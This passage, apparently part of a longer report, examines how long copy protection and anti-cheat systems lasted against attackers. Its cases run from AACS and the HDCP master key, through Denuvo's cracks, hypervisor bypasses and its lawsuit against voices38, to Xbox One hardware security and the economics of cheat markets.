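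Revocation worked as designed, but slowly. Player manufacturers had a contractual right to 90 days' notice so that they could update their products before new discs stopped playing on them. The first discs that the leaked keys could not unlock were due on 22 May 2007, about three months after a player's keys first appeared online. Customers who got the discs early confirmed that the old keys failed. On 17 May, five days before the release, the Antigua-based company SlySoft updated its copying program to handle the new discs. According to Princeton CITP's *AACS Updated, Broken Again* (2007), SlySoft had apparently extracted a key from a different player and kept it secret until the licensors had revoked all the others.

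If each revocation takes 90 days, an attacker with four secret keys can keep a working key in circulation for about a year by releasing them one at a time, and can use that year to extract more. Princeton CITP estimated that even with better contracts, licensors would need at least several weeks to revoke a key, because factories have to press and ship new discs. Revocation also protects only discs made after it, so a leaked key still opens existing discs and any copies of them.

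### The HDCP master key

HDCP (High-bandwidth Digital Content Protection), which Intel published as version 1.00 in February 2000, encrypts video on its way from a player to a television. A central authority uses one master secret to make a public and a private key for every device. If that secret became known, revoking keys could not repair the system. When two devices connect, they exchange public keys, and each combines the other's public key with its own private key. Both get the same number, which they use to encrypt the video.

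A miniature version shows how this works. Let the master secret be a table with the rows (3, 1) and (1, 2). The authority multiplies this table by a device's public key to get its private key. To find the shared key, a device multiplies the matching entries of its own private key and its partner's public key and adds the results:

| Device | Public key | Private key | Calculation | Shared key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
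| Player | (1, 0) | (3, 1) | 3 × 0 + 1 × 1 | 1 |
| Television | (0, 1) | (1, 2) | 1 × 1 + 2 × 0 | 1 |

The two private keys are also the two rows of the secret table. Anyone who extracts both has the whole master secret and can make valid keys for any number of new devices.

The real table has 40 rows and 40 columns, but the weakness is the same. *A Cryptanalysis of the High-bandwidth Digital Content Protection System* (Crosby, Goldberg and colleagues, 2001) showed that every private key is a linear function of the master secret, so 40 sufficiently different key pairs determine it, and an ordinary computer can then solve for it in seconds. In the paper's simulations, 40 random pairs were enough about 30% of the time, and 50 were enough 99.9% of the time. A manufacturer could buy 10,000 pairs for $16,000, so each licensee already held far more than it needed to recover the secret. Revocation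 can't stop this attack, because someone who can make new keys can always use one that isn't on the revocation list.

HDCP's designers wanted it to fit into fewer than 10,000 logic gates, so they invented their own cryptography. Crosby and colleagues thought a secure version using standard methods would take fewer than 30,000, and recommended abandoning the existing one. The Dutch cryptographer Niels Ferguson also found the flaw that year and told IT World Canada (2001) that an experienced person could recover the master key in about two weeks. He didn't publish the details because he feared prosecution or a lawsuit under the DMCA. Five years later, Princeton CITP's *HDCP Could Have Been Better* (2006) found no sign that the warnings had changed Hollywood's plans.

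In September 2010 somebody posted the HDCP master key online, and Intel confirmed that it was real. Dark Reading's *Intel Confirms HDCP Encryption Key Leak* and other reports called this a leak, which suggests an insider. But in their 2024 conference talk, *The master key*, segher and Wanda said they had derived the key themselves in 2010. Their account fits the 2001 prediction better than a theft from the authority's files would.

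By the public record, HDCP lasted more than ten years, four times as long as CSS, but few people would call it stronger. Within two years of the specification, cryptographers had explained how to break it, and anyone who did so privately had no need to announce it. Demand for a break was probably also low. *Master HDCP Key Cracked* (Schneier, 2010) quotes a prediction that pirates would need custom hardware to exploit the key, whereas they could run DeCSS on an ordinary PC. People who wanted to copy a film could also break the disc's protection instead of the cable's.

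Princeton CITP's *Understanding the HDCP Master Key Leak* predicted that consumers would notice little, because manufacturers would probably keep buying licences. In this view, HDCP had always done more to control who could make compatible equipment than to stop copying. The technical remedy was a new protocol, HDCP version 2, but Cryptography Engineering's *Reposted* (2012) still assumed that most readers had version 1 in their televisions. The industry could put a new protocol into new products much faster than people would replace their old ones.

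### Do new schemes last longest on their first title?

Grimshaw thinks his five exceptions lasted because their protection was new. He says crackers need time to understand an unfamiliar scheme, but once they do, removing it from the next game is routine. This is plausible, but his examples support it poorly.

SecuROM's online activation is the only scheme that appears twice in his list. He says that it did better the first time than the second, but the earlier game, *BioShock* (2007), lasted 10 days, and the later one, *Alone in the Dark* (2008), lasted 55. Other new schemes failed sooner. Crackers broke *Medal of Honor* (2010), the first game that Grimshaw knew of with SecuROM 8, a day before release. They took three days to bypass Electronic Arts' always-online system in *Command & Conquer 4*, the first game to use it.

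Grimshaw replies that SecuROM 8 kept the basic flaws of the previous version. He may be right, but if every new scheme that is cracked quickly is then judged not new enough, no result could count against the explanation. Memorable successes can also mislead by chance. Suppose ten games use a scheme and their order of release makes no difference to how long their protection lasts. The first game's protection will still last longest one time in ten, so someone who looks back over many schemes will find several that seem to have worked only once. A proper test would follow all the games that used a scheme, in order of release, and note each change the vendor made.

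The arcade and disc cases give clearer evidence that attackers reuse what they learn. With CSS, the same program that decrypted one film also decrypted the next. After breaking CPS2, hobbyists used the same method of extracting code on recent games for the Neo Geo, another company's competing system, and quickly got past its improved protection. An attack on one vendor's product can therefore shorten the time that another vendor's protection lasts.

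Revoking AACS keys made the published keys useless for new discs, but people still knew how to extract keys from players. SlySoft needed only one player whose key the licensors hadn't yet revoked. Capcom changed its protection more thoroughly. The last CPS1 boards had a custom chip, a battery and weak encryption, and pirates defeated all of it. CPS2 had a stronger cipher, and despite their experience with CPS1, pirates didn't produce a single working bootleg in six years.

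## Denuvo from 2014 to 2026

The team behind SecuROM, which protected two of the five long-lived games on Grimshaw's list, left Sony's disc business in a management buyout and set up a company in Salzburg, Austria. Its main product, Denuvo Anti-Tamper, first appeared in *FIFA 15* in September 2014. The software company Irdeto bought the firm in January 2018. Publishers such as Electronic Arts, Ubisoft and Capcom have used Denuvo on many of their biggest PC games. Crackers needed months for some of these games and hours for others, and the trend in cracking times reversed several times before a new kind of bypass appeared at the end of 2025.

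### How Denuvo protects a game

A protected game has to contact Denuvo's server before it will run. It sends details of the computer's hardware, and the server returns a token that works only on that machine. If someone copies the installed game and its token to another computer, the hardware won't match the token and the game won't start. A customer can activate a game on up to five machines in 24 hours, and replacing a computer's processor can make it count as a new machine.

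Denuvo spreads its licence checks through the game's own code, so a cracker can't defeat it by removing a single test at the start. Suppose a racing game has checks in 200 places, including the code that loads a track and the code that saves a result. If a cracker removes 199, the game may still fail two hours into play. The next game has different code, so the cracker has to repeat much of the work, whereas DeCSS could open every DVD.

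Denuvo also translates parts of the game into code for a private virtual machine. Collberg and colleagues ranked this form of obfuscation among the most effective and the slowest. Tom's Hardware's *A brief history of Denuvo DRM and the new hypervisor bypass* reports that this translation can undo weeks or months of a developer's optimization work. The company denies that Denuvo slows games down, but several reviewers have measured better performance without it.

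### From months to hours, and back

The Chinese cracking group 3DM announced its first success against Denuvo on 1 December 2014, after about a month of work. *FIFA 15* had been on sale for at least two months by then, but *Dragon Age: Inquisition* for only about two weeks. An improved version of Denuvo lasted much longer. In January 2016 3DM nearly gave up on *Just Cause 3* and predicted that pirated games would soon disappear. Techdirt's *Remember When Cracking Groups Said Denuvo Would End Game Piracy?* (2016) recalls that the wait for a crack had grown from days or weeks to months and was approaching a year. Tom's Hardware credits this version with about a year and a half of near-immunity, but Techdirt reported in August 2016 that 3DM's prediction had already failed.

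The table shows the later swings, using figures from Kotaku, PC Gamer's *Denuvo DRM cracks seem to be happening faster and faster* (2019) and Tom's Hardware.

| Period | Typical time to a crack | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| First half of 2017 | About a week | *Resident Evil 7*, 5 days; *Prey*, 8 days |
| By October 2017 | Hours | *Middle-earth: Shadow of War*, *Total War: Warhammer II* |
| 2018 | Often weeks or months | *Assassin's Creed: Odyssey*, 36 days; *FIFA 19*, 63; *Shadow of the Tomb Raider*, 64 |
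| Early 2019 | Days | *Metro Exodus*, 4 days; *Resident Evil 2*, 6; *Ace Combat 7*, 13 |
| 2020–2025 | Most games stayed uncracked | *Doom: The Dark Ages* (2025), cracked in 2026 |

Crackers sped up in 2017 because they had found a new method that required less reverse engineering of each game, according to PCGamesN's *Denuvo-protected games will continue to get cracked faster and faster*. By October, Techdirt's *Multiple Titles Using Denuvo Cracked On Release Day* (2017) described same-day cracks of several major games within about a week. Schneier (2017), in *Denuvo DRM Cracked within a Day of Release*, still called Denuvo probably the best protection for games, but questioned what it was worth to publishers if it couldn't last a day.

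Adding more obfuscation delayed cracks for longer. *Assassin's Creed Origins*, released in October 2017, combined Denuvo with a commercial obfuscator called VMProtect and Ubisoft's own protection, and crackers took about three months to break it. But they cracked some games in 2018 as quickly as ever, releasing *Final Fantasy XV* and *Hitman 2* before their official launch dates.

According to PC Gamer, about a dozen Denuvo games had come out in 2019, and crackers broke two of them on release day only because copies without Denuvo were available. *Anno 1800* was still uncracked after a month. Online games such as *The Division 2* are a poor test of Denuvo because a crack is of little use without the publisher's servers.

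At several points, very few people were cracking Denuvo. Techdirt's *Latest Denuvo Version Cracked Again By One Solo Hacker* (2018) credits much, if not most, of the work up to then to one person, Voksi, who had a personal grudge against Denuvo. Tom's Hardware counts apparently just two active crackers between 2020 and 2025, Empress and then voices38. Denuvo's long lifetimes in those years may therefore reflect a shortage of attackers as much as a stronger product. One cracker's retirement can add months to a protection's lifetime when breaking it takes rare skill and pays badly.

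The 68-day average that TorrentFreak compared with the delays for arcade games is hard to reconcile with these swings. It is too long for 2017 or early 2019 and far too short for the years after 2020. An average can easily be far from the figures for most games. For example, if five games last two days and another five last 134, the average is 68.

The figure also probably leaves out games that nobody had cracked yet. KitGuru's *Study shows Denuvo is only effective up to 12 weeks after release*, which covers research on 86 games released up to 2022, reports that Denuvo usually held for the first twelve weeks, or 84 days. If more than half of the games went uncracked for at least 84 days, and some for years, the overall average would almost certainly be well above 68. The two findings are consistent if 68 days is the average for cracked games only, but then a publisher can't use it to estimate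 how long a new game is likely to go uncracked.

### What a delay was worth

William Volckmann, an economist at the University of North Carolina, did the research that KitGuru describes. He studied how much revenue a game loses when it is cracked, using 86 Denuvo games released on Steam, the largest online store for PC games, between September 2014 and the end of 2022. For each week after release, he compared cracked games with those whose protection still worked.

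Publishers rarely release sales figures, so Volckmann estimated relative sales from the number of new Steam reviews and, for single-player games, the average number of active players. Reviews are a reasonable proxy because reviewers normally need a copy on their Steam account, which most pirates don't have. But a review doesn't show what the buyer paid. If a crack prompted an argument that led more owners to write reviews, the estimate would understate the lost sales.

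Volckmann found that a crack reduced a game's weekly revenue by about 19% on average. The effect on total revenue depended on when the crack appeared. Slashdot's *The True Cost of Game Piracy* gives a loss of 20% for a crack in the first week and 5% for one after six weeks, and the loss was close to zero after twelve. For an imaginary game that would earn $50 million without a crack, the estimates imply:

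| Crack appears | Share of revenue lost | Amount lost | Gain over a first-week crack |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the first week | 20% | $10 million | – |
| After six weeks | 5% | $2.5 million | $7.5 million |
| After twelve weeks or more | About 0% | About $0 | About $10 million |

Each week of delay is worth an average of $1.5 million over the five weeks between the first two rows, about $0.4 million over the next six weeks, and almost nothing after that.

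The reason is that most of a game's sales come early. As a rough rule,

revenue lost ≈ 20% × share of revenue still to come when the crack appears.

A 5% loss after six weeks therefore implies that about a quarter of the revenue was still to come. The true share may be higher, since heise's *Games* reports that a crack's weekly effect also shrinks as a game ages. A publisher can apply the rule to its own sales pattern. If a game earns 40% of its revenue in the first two weeks, protecting those two weeks saves about 8% of the total.

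By this rule, the 36 days that *Assassin's Creed: Odyssey* went uncracked were worth a good deal, and the four to six days of several 2019 games much less. In 2018 Irdeto argued that even one day mattered, citing its own research that 12% of illegal downloads happened within a day of a cracked copy appearing (TorrentFreak, 2018). But that day starts when the crack comes out, so delaying the crack by a month might only delay the same rush by a month. The figure also counts downloads, and many downloaders might never have bought the game.

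TechSpot reports that Denuvo protected about 15% of revenue on average across the whole sample. Heise gives the same average, with a median of 20%, but describes it as revenue lost to cracks. TechSpot's reading fits the other results better. If most games went uncracked for twelve weeks, the median loss to cracks should be near zero and the median saving close to the full 20%. An average saving of 15% would then fit a sample in which about three quarters of games got the full benefit and the rest almost none.

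The study compares protected games that crackers broke with protected games that they didn't. All 86 games launched with Denuvo, so the study doesn't show whether a publisher should use it at all. Some players refuse to buy games that use Denuvo, and those lost sales affect both groups. Publishers also pay for Denuvo, reportedly by the month, per activation or both. Volckmann concluded that there is little reason to keep it for more than three months, and several publishers remove it after the launch period.

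### Was the timing of cracks random?

Volckmann's comparison works only if crackers don't favour games whose sales would have followed a different pattern anyway. If they mostly cracked games that players were already losing interest in, sales of those games would drop faster than sales of uncracked ones even if piracy did no harm. Volckmann relied on what he called "the randomness with which Denuvo is cracked" (quoted by TweakTown).

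He tested this by looking for traits that predicted a fast crack. Price and user ratings didn't, and TechSpot reports that popularity, genre and gameplay didn't either. This is useful evidence, but with only 86 games the test can miss quite large differences. Suppose crackers break 40% of popular games within twelve weeks and 25% of the others. With 43 games in each group, we'd expect about 17 cracks against 11. Chance alone could easily produce a gap of six, so a standard statistical test would probably not detect the pattern.

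A game released in October 2017 was far more likely to be cracked within a day than one released in 2021. This difference doesn't bias the estimated effect of a crack on sales if sales decline at the same rate every year, or if the analysis compares only games from the same period. Otherwise, some of the apparent effect may come from changes in the market between those years.

TechSpot and Notebookcheck both report that the finding of randomness is limited to games that cracking groups are interested in. A game that nobody wants to pirate stays uncracked and ends up in the comparison group. In some years only one or two people were cracking these games, so the order in which games were cracked may also have depended on what those people liked to play.

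This could bias the estimate in either direction. If crackers prefer games with lasting demand, piracy will look less harmful than it is, because those games keep selling. It will look more harmful than it is if they prefer heavily advertised games with a short burst of sales. Cracks that were possible only because a publisher released an unprotected file are probably the closest to random, since that mistake has little to do with how well a game will sell, but there are too few of them for a separate estimate. The general pattern that early cracks cost publishers more than late ones is easier to trust than the exact figure of 20%, because it follows from how quickly games earn their money.

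### Bypasses beneath Windows

In December 2025 a group called MKDev published a working bypass for *Persona 5 Royal* that uses a hypervisor, a layer of software that runs beneath an operating system and controls what information the system gets about the computer's hardware. The bypass leaves the game and Denuvo's code unchanged. When the code checks the hardware, the hypervisor returns the details of a machine authorized to run the game. Denuvo runs as an ordinary program inside Windows, so it cannot directly inspect anything beneath Windows.

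Denuvo's checks are hard to remove because they are scattered through each game's code, but a bypass doesn't have to find them because it fakes the information about the computer that they rely on. All Denuvo games use the same kind of information, so a method of faking it for one game needs only modest changes to work for others. TechSpot reported in spring 2026 that one group of programmers was releasing bypasses for tens of games a day.

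How long Denuvo protected *Resident Evil Requiem*, released on 27 February 2026, depends on whether a bypass counts as a break. Tom's Hardware reports that a bypass was available one hour after release. voices38 took about a month and a half to crack the game, which DSOGaming called record time. *Crimson Desert* was bypassed on its release day, and Galaxus reports that *Pragmata* was bypassed before release.

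By late April 2026, HotHardware and others were reporting that every single-player Denuvo game except virtual-reality games had been cracked or bypassed. PCGamesN's *Denuvo dealt major blow* traces the claim to a popular cracking forum. OpenCritic's *There Are No More Remaining Uncracked Denuvo Games* describes how the list of unbroken games on CrackWatch, a Reddit community that follows piracy releases, shrank until it was empty. Anyone can download a release and check whether it works, so a false claim wouldn't last long. Most of the late releases were bypasses, and voices38 still described fully cracking a modern game as slow and complex.

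This collapse would raise the average lifetime of Denuvo games. If crackers had broken 100 games after an average of 68 days, and bypasses then opened another 50 that had lasted three years each, the average for all 150 would be about 410 days. An average of completed lifetimes includes a long-lived game only after its protection is defeated, so it can rise sharply just when the protection stops working.

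These bypasses put users at serious risk. Early versions made them turn off several of Windows' security features and install software, written by anonymous programmers, that had more control over the computer than Windows itself. If that software contained malicious code or a mistake, an attacker could take over the machine with little chance of detection. Tom's Hardware estimated that popular releases could expose at least hundreds of thousands of computers, and doubted that many players would turn the protections back on. Some well-known distributors of pirated games refused to carry the bypasses until the programmers dropped the most drastic requirements.

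Because of this risk, an early bypass may cost a publisher less than an early crack. Volckmann's games all came out before the hypervisor method existed, so his 20% can't simply be applied to bypasses. If half of would-be pirates buy the game rather than weaken their computers' security, the loss might be nearer 10%, but nobody has published a measurement. The difference may not last. Tom's Hardware quotes KiriGiri, a member of MKDev, as saying that the group had found a way to leave Windows' security features on.

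### Irdeto's response

Irdeto promised stronger versions of Denuvo that would not reduce games' performance, according to Tom's Hardware, or need deeper access to the customer's computer, according to HotHardware. That limits what Irdeto can do. KiriGiri argued that a program running inside Windows can never properly detect a hypervisor beneath it. HotHardware thought that Denuvo might find indirect signs of one, for instance in how long certain operations take, but at the risk of more trouble for honest customers. The programmers needed a few days instead of hours to get past the protection on at least one game, the *Mega Man Star Force Legacy Collection*, but by Volckmann's figures that delay is worth little.

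HotHardware also relayed a claim from an X account that the publisher 2K and Denuvo might make some games contact a server every 14 days. Regular checks would let Denuvo stop authorizing a copy it had come to distrust, which a single activation at the start doesn't allow. Part of the enforcement would then run on a machine the attacker doesn't control, though the game itself would stay on the player's computer. Paying customers could no longer play offline for more than two weeks, and they would depend on the server staying up. In November 2021, several Denuvo games stopped working, reportedly because the company had let a domain expire.

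Full cracks became faster too. voices38 cracked *Lego Batman: Legacy of the Dark Knight* on 22 May 2026, the day it came out. It was the first launch-day crack of a Denuvo game since *Hitman 2* in 2018. On 5 and 6 September, voices38 released cracks for five games in about 24 hours, including *Star Wars Outlaws* and *Mortal Kombat 1*. Notebookcheck reported that another cracker had returned at the same time with a crack for *Far Cry 5*.

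### The lawsuit against voices38

On 14 September 2026 Denuvo sued voices38 in a federal court in California over 26 games, from *FIFA 20* to *Resident Evil Requiem*. It sued under the anti-circumvention rules of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, the US law that the film studios had used against DeCSS. Denuvo couldn't sue for copyright infringement because the games belong to their publishers, as Van der Sar explains in *Denuvo Sues Game Cracker 'voices38' for Bypassing its Anti-Tamper DRM*.

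These rules ban the distribution of circumvention tools and also make it illegal to get round a digital lock that controls access to a copyrighted work. Anyone harmed by the circumvention can sue, even if they don't own the copyright and can't show that anyone made a pirated copy. Denuvo argues that cracks damage its business, which is selling protection to publishers. The law covers bypasses as well as cracks, so the difference between them matters much less in court than it does to players.

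Breaking copy protection can be illegal even when the protection is weak. The film studios won in court after CSS, the encryption on DVDs, had already been broken. Legal protection can therefore outlast technical protection, but only against people whom a court can identify and reach.

Denuvo wants damages and an order that bars voices38 from circumventing its product in any current or future game. The list of 26 games was out of date when the company filed it, because voices38 had already released more cracks. VGC's *Denuvo sues game hacker for releasing 'cracks' for 26 games* (2026) quotes the cracker's public reply: "All is fine. Everything will continue as normal."

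The suit may have had more effect on people it didn't name. Two weeks later, TweakTown's *Piracy group behind hypervisor-based Denuvo bypasses disbands following Denuvo's lawsuit against voices38* (2026) reported that the group had shut down after a member cited legal action as a concern. The shutdown probably slowed the release of new bypasses, but other programmers can still use the method because MKDev published an explanation of it.

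Denuvo didn't know who voices38 was, but it had the cracker's Discord user ID, Reddit account and seven Steam profiles, and had traced some cryptocurrency transactions to an exchange called FixedFloat. According to Van der Sar's *Denuvo Asks Court to Unmask Game Cracker 'voices38', Reveals Crypto Transactions*, the company first asked the platforms directly, but Reddit and Valve, which runs Steam, wouldn't share user data without a legal order, and Discord didn't answer. In October, after Denuvo dropped its requests for payment and login data, the court let it subpoena all three.

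The subpoenas failed to identify voices38. On 28 November, *Denuvo versus voices38* (Sobiraj, 2026) reported that Reddit had refused to provide any information and that Discord had too little data to help. One of the Steam accounts disappeared on the day the court approved the subpoenas, and the others contained nothing that identified their owner. Denuvo asked the court for another 90 days, until 15 March 2027. Van der Sar reports in *Denuvo Fails to Unmask Game Cracker 'voices38', Eyes Private Tracker and Crypto* that the company now plans to pursue email and internet providers, a private file-sharing site and the cryptocurrency trail. The billing data and internet addresses point to several countries, which will make this harder. voices38 has kept releasing cracks.

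Denuvo therefore began December without a named defendant. If voices38 never appears in court, the company could still ask for a default judgment. An injunction won that way wouldn't stop an anonymous cracker from working, but it would help Denuvo get platforms to remove the cracker's accounts and download links.

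## Game consoles and anti-cheat systems

Denuvo runs on PCs that somebody else designed, so it couldn't detect a layer of software beneath Windows that fed it false information. A console maker designs the whole machine and can build secrets and checks into its main chip. Microsoft's Xbox One kept attackers out of its lowest layer for more than twelve years, far longer than its rivals did. Companies that run online games on PCs don't control the player's machine, but they keep part of the game on their own servers and can change the rest at any time. Their protection has no single date of failure, because cheats repeatedly stop working and return.

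### The Xbox One's design

Console makers often sell the machine for less than it costs to build and earn the money back on games, so piracy threatens their business. 3mdeb's *Platform Security Summit 2019 impressions. Part 1* (2019) summarizes a talk by Tony Chen, a Microsoft engineer who worked on Xbox security. Chen's team treated the owner as the attacker. An owner can tap or replace any component, so the team trusted only the main chip, and not the memory, hard drive or disc drive. They trusted the chip because altering something so small takes equipment that a hobbyist can't afford. They aimed to make an attack cost more than ten games, or about $600.

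The expense of finding a flaw protects consoles only if the attack is also expensive to repeat on each one. If somebody spends $500,000 finding a flaw, and a million owners can then exploit it with a $20 part, each break costs about $20.50, less than the price of a new game.

*SoK: A Security Architect's View of Printed Circuit Board Attacks* (Harrison, Jessurun and Tehranipoor, 2024) describes a contest between Microsoft and attackers that lasted most of the Xbox 360's life. The console encrypted and checked its most important software, but its disc drives were poorly protected, and altered drives could play copied games. Microsoft released a series of revised drives, and attackers got past nearly all of them. At one point, sellers offered kits that helped amateurs drill into a chip at the right spot and depth. Only the final version of the hardware had no known physical attack, and by then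 millions of people owned earlier versions.

The Xbox 360's main processor could read important secrets, so anyone who took control of it could read them too. In the Xbox One, a separate security processor inside the main chip uses the secret keys without revealing them to the chip's other parts. Games, system functions and hardware drivers run in separate compartments, and each compartment's memory is encrypted with its own key, so a flaw in one doesn't give an attacker access to the others.

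Microsoft could also repair or replace nearly all of the software. RE//verse's *Hacking the Xbox One* (2026), the abstract of the talk that announced the eventual break, says that the keys changed with updates. Someone who broke one version therefore couldn't decrypt later updates or new games. Mike Hearn, a commenter in a Hacker News discussion of the break, adds that Microsoft's servers could check whether a console had installed a repair and reject it if it hadn't. The exception was the boot ROM, the first code that runs at startup, which no update can change because it is part of the chip.

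### The break in 2026

Microsoft released the Xbox One in November 2013. In March 2026, the security researcher Markus Gaasedelen showed how to take control of its boot ROM. He found that briefly disturbing the chip's power supply at precise moments could make the processor skip instructions, so he used this instead of looking for an error in the code.

Two such disturbances had to work during the same start-up. Semiconductor Engineering's *Breaking The "Unhackable" Xbox One* reports that each succeeded about once in a hundred tries, so both succeeded together about once in 10,000. If each try took ten seconds, one success would take an average of 28 hours. These odds are for well-tuned equipment, and the tuning took millions of restarts and custom-built hardware.

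The attack gives control over every level of the system, and *Microsoft Xbox One Hacked* (Schneier, 2026) relays Gaasedelen's view that Microsoft can't patch it. But Pure Xbox reports that the attack affects only the original 2013 model, not the later Xbox One S and X. A Microsoft presentation, Weston's *Hardening With Hardware* (2018), had already listed protection against this kind of attack among the One X's features. TechSpot expects little practical harm to Microsoft because newer consoles have largely replaced the Xbox One. The protection outlasted the years when the console earned money, as Microsoft needed it to.

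According to the public record, the boot ROM went unbroken for about twelve years and four months. The first private success came at least ten months before the talk. ConsoleMods Wiki's *Xbox One:Scene History* records that "Doom" (Gaasedelen's online name) ran code in the boot ROM on 12 May of 2025 or an earlier year.

People had already broken other parts of the system by then. In 2024 two researchers released Collateral Damage, an exploit that gave users full control over the compartment that runs apps on the Xbox One and the newer Series X and S. De Meo explains in *Xbox Series X New Kernel Exploit Collateral Damage Released Online* that it didn't allow piracy. Commenters in the Hacker News discussion also point out that people had already extracted decrypted copies of games. These copies were of little use for piracy on an ordinary console, which would still run only software that Microsoft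 had approved. The games therefore stopped being secret before Microsoft lost control over what the consoles could run.

### How long other consoles lasted

| Console | Released | Early public breaks | Time from release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xbox 360 | November 2005 | Owners ran their own software by early 2007 | 12 to 16 months |
| PlayStation 3 | November 2006 | First successful attack in early 2010, full break in December 2010 | 3 to 4 years |
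| PlayStation 4 | November 2013 | Hackers gave a talk on their work in 2015 | About 2 years |
| Switch | March 2017 | Extensive modification by early 2019 | Less than 2 years |
| Xbox One | November 2013 | Boot ROM broken in March 2026, 2013 model only | 12 years 4 months |

Michael Steil's *Playstation 3 Hacking* gives 12 months as the time it took to hack the Xbox 360, but the flaw that let people run Linux became public in March 2007, 16 months after release. Piracy started sooner than either figure suggests. A timeline in the Chaos Computer Club's *Console Hacking 2010* (2010), slides by the hacking group fail0verflow, puts the first altered disc drives before the flaw became public.

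It is less clear when the PlayStation 4's protection failed. *Guarding Against Physical Attacks* (Chen, 2019) reports that the Xbox One and the PlayStation 4 both went almost six years without a crack that allowed piracy or cheating. But fail0verflow presented work on the PlayStation 4 in 2015. According to its notes in *Console Hacking 2015*, the group at first dismissed the console as a glorified PC, but changed its mind after finding the hardware more unusual than expected. Participants in the Hacker News discussion also say that hackers broke the PlayStation 4 long before the Xbox One. For the Switch, *The Power of Physical Access* (Trent, 2019) reports "devastating capabilities" less than two years after launch, which gives only an upper limit on how long its protection lasted.

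### Strong hardware or weak motives?

Gaasedelen's attack is direct evidence that the hardware mattered, because even an expert who knew the general design, which Chen had explained in public, needed special equipment and an enormous number of attempts. By contrast, people could attack the Xbox 360's disc drives with a kit they bought. But difficulty can't explain everything, since skilled attackers choose which systems to work on.

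The PlayStation 3 shows how much hackers' motives can matter. Sony originally let owners install Linux, a free operating system, so people who wanted to run their own programs had no need to break the console's security. In 2009 Sony released a slimmer model without this option, and in April 2010 it removed the option from existing consoles. GamesIndustry.biz's *Hackers destroy PS3 security in response to OtherOS removal* reports that fail0verflow said it published a complete break that December because Sony had removed the option.

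The order of events complicates this explanation. The first successful attack came in early 2010, before the April removal, so the removal can't have caused it, although the slim model might have. The complete break came about 15 months after the slim model's release, close to the Xbox 360's figure. Steil, writing while the PlayStation 3 was still unbroken, saw a clear correlation between the quality of a console's security and the time it took to hack. The PlayStation 3 would have seemed to support this strongly, but its support for Linux may have delayed the break as much as its encryption did.

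Microsoft's Developer Mode similarly lets Xbox One owners run their own apps, including emulators of older consoles. According to Windows Central's *The original Xbox One has reportedly been jailbroken*, parts of the community therefore considered hacking unnecessary. The mode doesn't let anyone play pirated games, but it may still have delayed piracy. Steil's table shows that people often broke a device to run Linux or homemade programs, and piracy followed as a side effect. However, Microsoft opened Developer Mode to ordinary consoles only in 2016, so it can't explain the lack of piracy in the console's first two years.

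The third explanation is that there was little on the Xbox One worth stealing. Many of its games also came out on PC, where piracy was easier, and a commenter on Hacker News concluded that the console's best protection was that nobody cared enough to hack it. That is one commenter's opinion, and it seems overstated. According to ConsoleMods Wiki, hobbyists copied the contents of the console's internal storage within days of its release and kept publishing flaws for years. Most of those flaws were in software that Microsoft could repair.

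We can't measure each factor's contribution from a single console that had all of them. Most plausibly, the hardware defeated casual attackers, while Developer Mode and the PC versions gave the few capable attackers less reason to spend years on it. A company that copied only the chip might be protected for less than twelve years.

### Cheating in online games

Most cheats for online shooters are either wallhacks, which show the player where opponents are hiding, or aimbots, which aim the player's weapon automatically. Anti-cheat systems try to detect or block both. In a review of the technical literature, Alangari and Alharbi (2025) sort the defences by where they run: on the game company's server, in ordinary software on the player's machine, in the core of the operating system, or in trusted hardware.

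*Checks in ordinary software* compare the game's files with approved copies, look for known cheating tools and obstruct attempts to inspect the running game. Obfuscation makes cheats harder to write, but a cheat that runs with the same privileges as the anti-cheat program can often hide from it or alter what it finds.

*Checks in the kernel*, the core of the operating system, can detect much more. Windows normally runs a program there only if Microsoft has signed it, and cheat makers don't get signatures. Many of them exploit flaws in legitimate signed drivers, the small programs that control hardware. Anti-cheat makers respond by blocking drivers with known flaws. *Watching the Watchers* (Collins, Muench and Chothia, 2025) examined four such drivers that criminals had used to spread ransomware or other malware, and found that several anti-cheat systems blocked all four.

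The most intrusive anti-cheat system studied is Vanguard, from Riot Games, the publisher of *Valorant*. It loads when the computer starts, whether or not anyone plays the game, and hides the most useful parts of *Valorant*'s memory from everything except approved parts of the game. Players objected on privacy and security grounds when Riot introduced it. Because Vanguard runs in the kernel, a fault in it can crash the whole computer. Some cheaters now avoid the kernel by reading the memory with a separate hardware device.

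*Judgement on the server* requires no access to the player's machine. A server can reject impossible moves and flag players who aim with inhuman speed or accuracy. Cheat makers have responded with aimbots that imitate a good human player. Stricter tests can catch more cheaters, but they also flag more honest players. Suppose 1% of a million players cheat, and a test flags 90% of them but only 0.1% of honest players. If everyone flagged is banned, 9,000 cheaters and 990 honest players are banned, so about one ban in ten is a mistake.

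A server can also withhold information. A wallhack can't show an opponent whose position the server hasn't sent. But the server has to send that position slightly before the opponent comes into view, or the opponent would appear out of nowhere.

A ban punishes a cheater by taking away the account and everything earned on it, but the player can open a new one, often at no cost when the game is free. Some companies therefore also record the serial numbers of the computer's parts and block the machine, though sellers offer tools that disguise those numbers. *Overwatch 2* requires a new phone number for each new account. Some systems delay bans so that the cheat's maker can't tell which behaviour was detected.

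### What updates do to a cheat

A cheat relies on the locations in the computer's memory where the game stores things such as a player's health or position. When the developer rebuilds the game for an update, those locations change, and the cheat's maker has to find them again. In *Anti-Cheat*, Collins, Poulopoulos and colleagues (2024) tracked cheat sellers' listings when the shooter *The Finals* received two updates within days of each other. Half of the cheats they were following went offline within a day of the first update. After the second, five went offline for between two and seven days and then came back.

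The share of time that a cheat works therefore depends on how often updates break it and how long repairs take:

share of time working = 1 − (repair time ÷ time between breaks)

If an update breaks a cheat every 14 days and the cheat's maker needs two days to repair it, the cheat works 86% of the time. If the repair takes seven days, it works half the time. The game's developer can reduce that share by updating more often or by making each repair harder. The defence doesn't have to be unbreakable, but the developer has to keep maintaining it.

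When an update is the same for every player, a cheat maker only has to adapt the cheat once. Collins, Muench and Chothia describe a system that gives each player a slightly different version of the game and keeps changing it. The memory locations, the encryption of important values and the order of the code all vary. A cheat maker must then either produce a separate cheat for each version or write one that can work on a version it wasn't built for, which is harder.

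### The market for cheats

*Anti-Cheat*, by researchers at the universities of Birmingham and Warwick, is unusual because it both tests defences and measures the market. The team ran 14 experiments on each of 11 popular PC shooters between September and December 2023. These included altering game files, opening suspicious tools and trying to insert harmless code. The team recorded whether the anti-cheat system blocked the attempt, crashed the game, banned the account or did nothing, then used the results to rank the games by the strength of their defences.

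They also followed the status pages of nine cheat-selling sites for 37 days. Sellers use these pages to tell customers whether each cheat currently works. The table shows six of the games.

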